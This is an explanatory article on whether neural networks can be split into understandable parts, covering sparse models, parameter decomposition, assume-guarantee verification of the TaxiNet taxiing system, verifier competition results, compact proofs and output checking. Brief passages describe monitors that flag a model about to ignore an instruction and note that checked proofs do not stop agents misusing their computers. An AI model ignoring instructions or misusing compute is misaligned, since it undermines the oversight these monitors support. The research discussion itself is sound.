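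Csordás and colleagues found independent evidence that such a division is possible. In networks that classify small photographs, some weights mattered almost exclusively to one class. When they deleted the weights for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. But a class is a convenient unit only because the designers gave each one its own output. If several classes depend on the same detector for curves, each class's module needs its own copy. A language model has no comparable list of classes, and nobody could write one module for each thing it might be asked to do.

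Engineers can also change the training so that parts are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then deleted everything that a given task did not need. One task was to close a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the point where the text ends, and a person can follow every step. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

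Forcing more weights to zero makes the models worse at predicting text, but Gao and colleagues could get a better combination of capability and clarity with a larger network. This supports a narrower version of the case for compactness, since having few connections per neuron helped, but so did having many neurons in total. The researchers had not managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

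Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts of an ordinary network without retraining it. Masks have to keep or delete a whole weight, but several mechanisms may use the same weight. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey therefore write each table of weights as a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. To check the second condition, the method randomly removes some or all of the components labeled irrelevant to an input and tests whether the output stays the same.

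A table that copies two numbers unchanged shows why the second condition is necessary:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sums are exact. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, each input needs only one component of the first sum but both components of the second, so the method favors the first. In small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the method recovered those mechanisms well. Its results in a large language model are much harder to judge because nobody knows the true mechanisms to compare them with.

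### What single neurons reveal

All these methods assume that the natural parts of a network are hard to see. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that individual neurons were the wrong parts to study, because one neuron might respond to several unrelated concepts. Two papers questioned this view in late 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if researchers look at each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

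If these findings hold for other models, large networks have more usable structure than Boiten's account allows, even though no one trained them to have it. The findings would also make larger parts easier to search for, because researchers could start from units they can name.

But a list of what each neuron does is far from an explanation of the network, because it leaves out how the neurons interact. ARC could not fully explain a network with only sixteen neurons because the neurons were densely connected. The addition experiment also suggests that a neuron with one function may have duplicates elsewhere.

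On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from that goal towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

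Such a monitor can be useful without any division of the network into parts. If it detects that a model is about to ignore an instruction, an engineer can stop that run. But to predict how the model will behave in a system that nobody has run yet, the engineer needs an explanation that covers inputs no monitor has processed. Naming most of a network's neurons does not yet provide that explanation. An explanation precise enough to shorten a proof about the network would also have to cover how the neurons interact.

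## Proving and checking properties of composed systems

A monitor can stop a run that is going wrong, but sometimes people need to know in advance that a system will be safe on every run. Tests usually can't establish this because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them, but it has to use descriptions of the system's parts, and if those are long, the proof soon becomes too long to finish. The case for compact parts is therefore strongest when safety has to be proved.

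### Promises that chain

Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each part of a system a contract, which states that if the part's input meets a certain condition, its output will have a certain property. Contracts can be chained when the property that one part guarantees satisfies the condition that the next part needs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed using such contracts for autonomous systems that contain deep networks.

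*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to an experimental system that steers aeroplanes along taxiways. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet receives a camera picture and estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

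Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be the controller together with the plane's movement, and *M*<sub>2</sub> the camera together with the network. The notation ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ means that any system containing *M* has property *P* if the system satisfies the assumption *A*. The rule for combining the two halves is

$$\frac{\langle A,\,M_1,\,P\rangle\qquad\langle \text{true},\,M_2,\,A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\,M_1\parallel M_2,\,P\rangle}$$

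If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. Here, if the controller keeps the plane safe whenever the estimates satisfy *A*, and the camera and network always produce such estimates, the whole system is safe.

In the simplest version of the model, the plane is left of the line, near it or right of it, and points left, straight ahead or right. Suppose it is on the right and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway and another right turn would turn it too far, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight ahead" and "near the line, pointing right". So the network only has to be guaranteed to output one of these three in this position, which means it can be off by one category in distance or heading, but not both.

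A program can work out all these promises without examining the network. It starts by allowing any estimate, traces which ones could lead to an accident and forbids only those. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates, because the system does not know the plane's true position while it is moving. That assumption was compact, with 7 states for the simplest version, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and plane. For a version with 303 possible estimates, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and took about 82 seconds to compute.

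The researchers could thus prove the first statement in the rule, and the result does not depend on the network's size. They called a formal proof of the second statement infeasible, both because the network is complex and because nobody can describe mathematically what a camera will see in all conditions. A more compact network would remove only the first of these obstacles.

### Using a promise that nobody has proved

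Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed a monitor that checks each of the network's estimates against the assumption while the plane is moving. In their model, the plane with this monitor never broke either safety rule. They also used TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images to estimate how often it would violate the assumption. The probability of at least one violation approached 1 as journeys got longer, even for the more accurate of two versions of the network. The system therefore needs a safe response when the monitor raises an alarm, such as stopping on the taxiway, which isn't possible in the air.

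Contracts also don't measure how dangerous it is when a part violates its guarantee. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the network's guarantee with a table of probabilities. For each true position of the plane, the table gives the probability of each estimate, based on images taken in that position. The paper uses separate tables for different conditions, because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

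From such a table and a model of the controller, a program can summarise a whole stretch of taxiing. The summary has two parts. The list *b* gives the probability of an accident from each starting position, and the table *A* gives the probability of ending in each position without one. Two stretches combine as

$$(A_1,b_1)\,;\,(A_2,b_2)=(A_1A_2,\;\,b_1+A_1b_2)$$

Suppose a plane that starts near the line has a 0.1% chance of an accident during a bright stretch, a 90% chance of ending near the line and a 9.9% chance of ending to one side. In the dark stretch that follows, the chance of an accident is 1% if the plane starts near the line and 5% if it starts to one side. The total risk is 0.1% + 0.9 × 1% + 0.099 × 5%, or about 1.5%.

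The size of these summaries depends on the number of positions and estimates, not on the number of parameters in the network. They are a good counterexample to the premise that large networks have no short, useful summary, though only for one narrow job. Their accuracy depends on the images used to make them, so a table made in clear weather may be wrong in fog. The calculation also draws a new estimate independently at each step, whereas a network that misreads a shadow in one image will probably misread it in the next.

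### How guarantees weaken

Combining short guarantees about components can give a guarantee about the whole system that is true but too loose to be useful. Suppose a system has ten stages, and all we know about each is that it can at most double an error in its input. Together, these guarantee only that the system multiplies errors by at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. If a sensor may be wrong by a millimetre, the guarantee only limits the error in the final output to about a metre.

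The true effect can be far smaller. Suppose each stage takes two numbers and applies

$$(x,\,y)\mapsto\left(\tfrac{y}{2},\;2x\right)$$

An error of 1 in *x* becomes an error of 2 in the second output. The next stage halves that number and returns it to the first position, so the error is 1 again. After ten stages, both numbers and their errors are the same as at the start. The bound of 1,024 is 1,024 times too large because "at most doubles an error" leaves out which errors a stage doubles and which it halves.

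A summary that included the whole rule would show the cancellation. Including it is easy for this stage, but the complete rule for a large network is the network itself. Composing opaque parts therefore means choosing between short summaries, which give loose guarantees, and long ones, which are hard to reason with. Structure allows a summary to be both short and precise.

Engineers could instead require that no stage amplifies errors, so that the bound never grows. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this works poorly for language models. Limits on amplification still give pessimistic bounds when combined across layers, and they prevent the sharp attention that a transformer needs to pick out one word and ignore the rest.

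### What verification programs can handle

Programs that verify networks start with a range for each input and work out the range of each neuron in turn. The resulting bounds can be too loose, as with the absolute-value network from the discussion of merging, max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). If *x* is between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the bound on the sum is 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together. The program can get this exact bound by treating positive and negative *x* separately, since one unit is zero in each case.

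Each neuron of this kind may require such a split, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, cases. Good bounds rule out most of these cases in practice, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. It is as hard as a large family of search problems that no known method always solves quickly.

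Even a small network with one hidden layer can be very hard to verify, because a logic puzzle can be turned into such a network. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The requirement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes a single neuron, max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*), which outputs 1 if the inputs break the requirement and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such neuron per requirement. (A few more neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) The total can be zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that it is never zero means proving that the puzzle has no solution. With 100 variables, that means excluding about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

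Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how current programs perform. Solving a problem means either proving that a property holds or finding an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results and those of PyRAT, which came third, varied widely between kinds of network:

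| Network | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| VGG-16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 15 |

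These results show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem about both the largest network, VGG-16, and the smallest, the drone controller, and PyRAT did much better on the largest than on the smallest. Only four of the 13 entrants solved any VGG-16 problems, and only four solved any drone problems. The table is not a fair test of size, because the two sets of problems differed. The drone problems involved checking whether a controller is stable throughout a region of possible states, while the VGG-16 problems involved checking whether small changes to particular photographs, sometimes to a single pixel, could alter the answer.

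Assume-guarantee reasoning can also help within one network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) cuts a network between layers and treats the pieces as separate parts. Each part guarantees a range for every signal it passes across a cut. Ranges computed directly are often too wide to prove the final property, and ranges taken from sample runs are often too narrow to hold for every input. The program therefore tries a range in between and, if necessary, widens it until it can prove that the range holds. In the paper's small example, ranges of ±5 and ±10 for two signals were too wide to prove the final property, but ranges of ±4 and ±7 were narrow enough, and the program could prove them.

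The main benefit is that the program needs to hold only one piece in memory at a time. On seven networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing programs, which ran out of memory on the deeper networks. Nobody had designed the pieces as modules or worked out what their signals meant. For this kind of proof, the network can be cut at any convenient point, provided the ranges are narrow enough.

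None of this yet extends to whole language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explains that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them. A practical proof needs a set of inputs with a simple description, such as a formal grammar, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

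### Shorter proofs from better understanding

People who understand how a network works can prove things about it with much less computing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much less in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Like ARC, the researchers wanted to establish accuracy by reasoning about the parameters, but with a guaranteed minimum instead of an estimate.

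The simplest proof runs the model on all 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 inputs. To shorten it, the researchers used what they had learned about the models' attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs its inputs against one another. The models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copy the numbers they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore consider only the largest number, the last number and one possible distraction, which gives at most 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144 combinations. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

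| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is incomplete. In the part of the model that directs attention, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but many small leftovers remain. Ignoring one group of leftovers hardly changed accuracy, but a proof has to account for all of them. If nobody knows how they combine, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination.

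Suppose 100 unexplained terms each raise or lower a score by 0.1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof fails because it has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained terms structureless errors and consider their accumulation a key challenge for the method. One proof that bounded some of them only by their overall size guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%.

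Researchers can also use compact proofs to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The paper lists later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) put formal bounds on explanations of real language models. Researchers often explain a layer by training a simpler stand-in whose internal signals have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the stand-in's output can differ from what it is meant to reproduce when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, an early language model, the bound was larger in later layers. Loose bounds can't fully explain the increase, because the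 largest differences they found by searching for bad cases also grew.

Training a stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven bound by about 90% in one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest labels were guaranteed to stay the same. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

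Ladner and Althoff's bounds cannot yet be chained from one layer to the next. Their verifier cannot follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they estimated the possible signals at each layer from examples. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs from the first attention layer of GPT-2 to the second, which is still far from covering a complete model.

### Building the meaning in

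Developers could build models whose parts have meanings from the start, instead of explaining a network after it is finished. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) set out a mathematical framework for this in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. They draw a model as a string diagram, where boxes stand for processes and wires for the quantities that pass between them. They can draw a transformer this way too, but most of its wires carry numbers that mean nothing to people. They call a model compositionally interpretable if it has a rich structure of wires and boxes that people can interpret. Examples include causal models, as well as language models whose diagrams follow the grammar of a text.

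Suppose a bank's model has one box that works out an affordable payment from income and debts, another that estimates risk from past repayments, and a third that makes the decision from those two results. Such a diagram supports three kinds of argument:

- **No influence.** If no path leads from the applicant's postcode to the decision, changing the postcode alone cannot change the decision.
- **Surgery.** An analyst can fix the affordable payment at £500 and see what the decision would be, whatever the income.
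- **Rewriting.** If the risk box treats two repayment records as equivalent, an analyst can replace one with the other anywhere in the diagram without changing the result.

The first argument requires sparse connections rather than few parameters, so it holds even if every box is an enormous network. Explanations that refer to an "affordable payment" also require the wire to keep representing one. Joint training can change what a wire represents, as in the cable example, where "length" stopped representing the cable's length. Tull and colleagues leave open how to learn models with meaningful structure from data.

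Two AI safety researchers, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, disagreed about a related plan. Filan's approach was to train a whole network, with some pressure to form modules, and then work out how it functions. Another participant defended the plan by pointing out that people understand laptops, one component at a time, because manufacturers developed them gradually. Shah replied that Filan's plan was more like having to understand a laptop that fell out of the sky before anyone had made one.

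Developers could imitate laptop makers by training a few small networks, understanding them, building larger ones from them and repeating the process. Shah agreed that this would give developers the same kind of understanding, but he objected that making modules one at a time would be much less competitive than training everything together. He also suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network as a whole, study its modules and use them in training a more capable one.

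Later work partly supports Shah. Nobody has a complete account of a large finished network, and OpenAI's sparse models were easier to understand but somewhat less capable. But FlexOlmo's separately trained experts matched a single model that used the same amount of computing. Separate training may therefore reduce performance less than Shah feared, although nobody understood how those experts worked internally, and that understanding was the purpose of building in stages.

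### Checking the output instead of the part

The main reply to the case for compactness is that people often don't need a guarantee about a part if they can check its output. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. People or programs can write a proof in complete detail in the programming language Lean. A small core program, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

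The kernel's contract is ⟨true, kernel, "every accepted proof is valid"⟩, where "true" means that the guarantee requires no assumptions about the prover. The kernel, which checks the proofs, must be compact and trustworthy, but the prover, or any number of provers working together, can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

Thousands of agents worked on OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody could have predicted the result from descriptions of those agents, but a computer can check the proof, so mathematicians can know it is valid without trusting the agents or retracing their work.

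Someone still has to read the statement that a proof proves. A checker would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because no such numbers exist. If someone makes a similar mistake when stating a theorem, the proof may be valid but worthless. The check also covers only the proof, so it doesn't protect against anything else the agents do, such as misusing the computers they run on.

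Neural network verifiers could also pair a complicated searcher with a simple checker. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. When a program reports an input that breaks a property, the organisers run the network on that input. They have no comparable check for a report that a property holds, and accept it unless another program finds a valid counterexample.

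A program called ACT, which came tenth, reported that the property held in all 200 problems about vision transformers, while the winner could prove only 123. The creators of those problems had already removed any for which they found counterexamples, so a program that approved everything would have got the same score on them as ACT. ACT may be right about all 200, but the competition's results can't confirm it.

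Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Some already do, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that these proofs tend to be extremely large, and studies ways to shrink them. Verifiers that can handle realistic networks simplify a network before analyzing it, which earlier proof-producing verifiers could not do. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues therefore split the proof into two parts. One shows that the simplified network has the property, and the other shows that the result carries over to the original.

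Software is a promising area for this approach because a program can be checked against a formal specification. But somebody has to write the specifications, and those for separate functions must fit together. One function might be specified to return a result of at least zero while the next requires a number greater than zero. Each can be correct by its own specification, yet the pair fails when the result is exactly zero. A verifier can reject specifications that don't fit together, but it can't supply ones that do. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on writing specifications for programs of two to five interacting functions in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and found that the models still struggled.

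A check also has to be complete. To check a sorted list, a program must confirm that the items are in order and that they are the same items as in the original list. Without the second test, an empty list would pass. Both tests take little computation, so a bank could safely use an opaque network to sort lists.

Many tasks given to language models have no such check, often because nobody can specify the right answer. Others have a check that costs too much, such as a clinical trial for a proposed drug. Voting between several answers can help, but not if they share a mistake. A second language model can judge the first one's work, but people need a reason to trust the judge. For a summary of a contract, a simple program can confirm that every quotation appears in the original, but a person has to read the contract to be sure that the summary hasn't left out an important clause.
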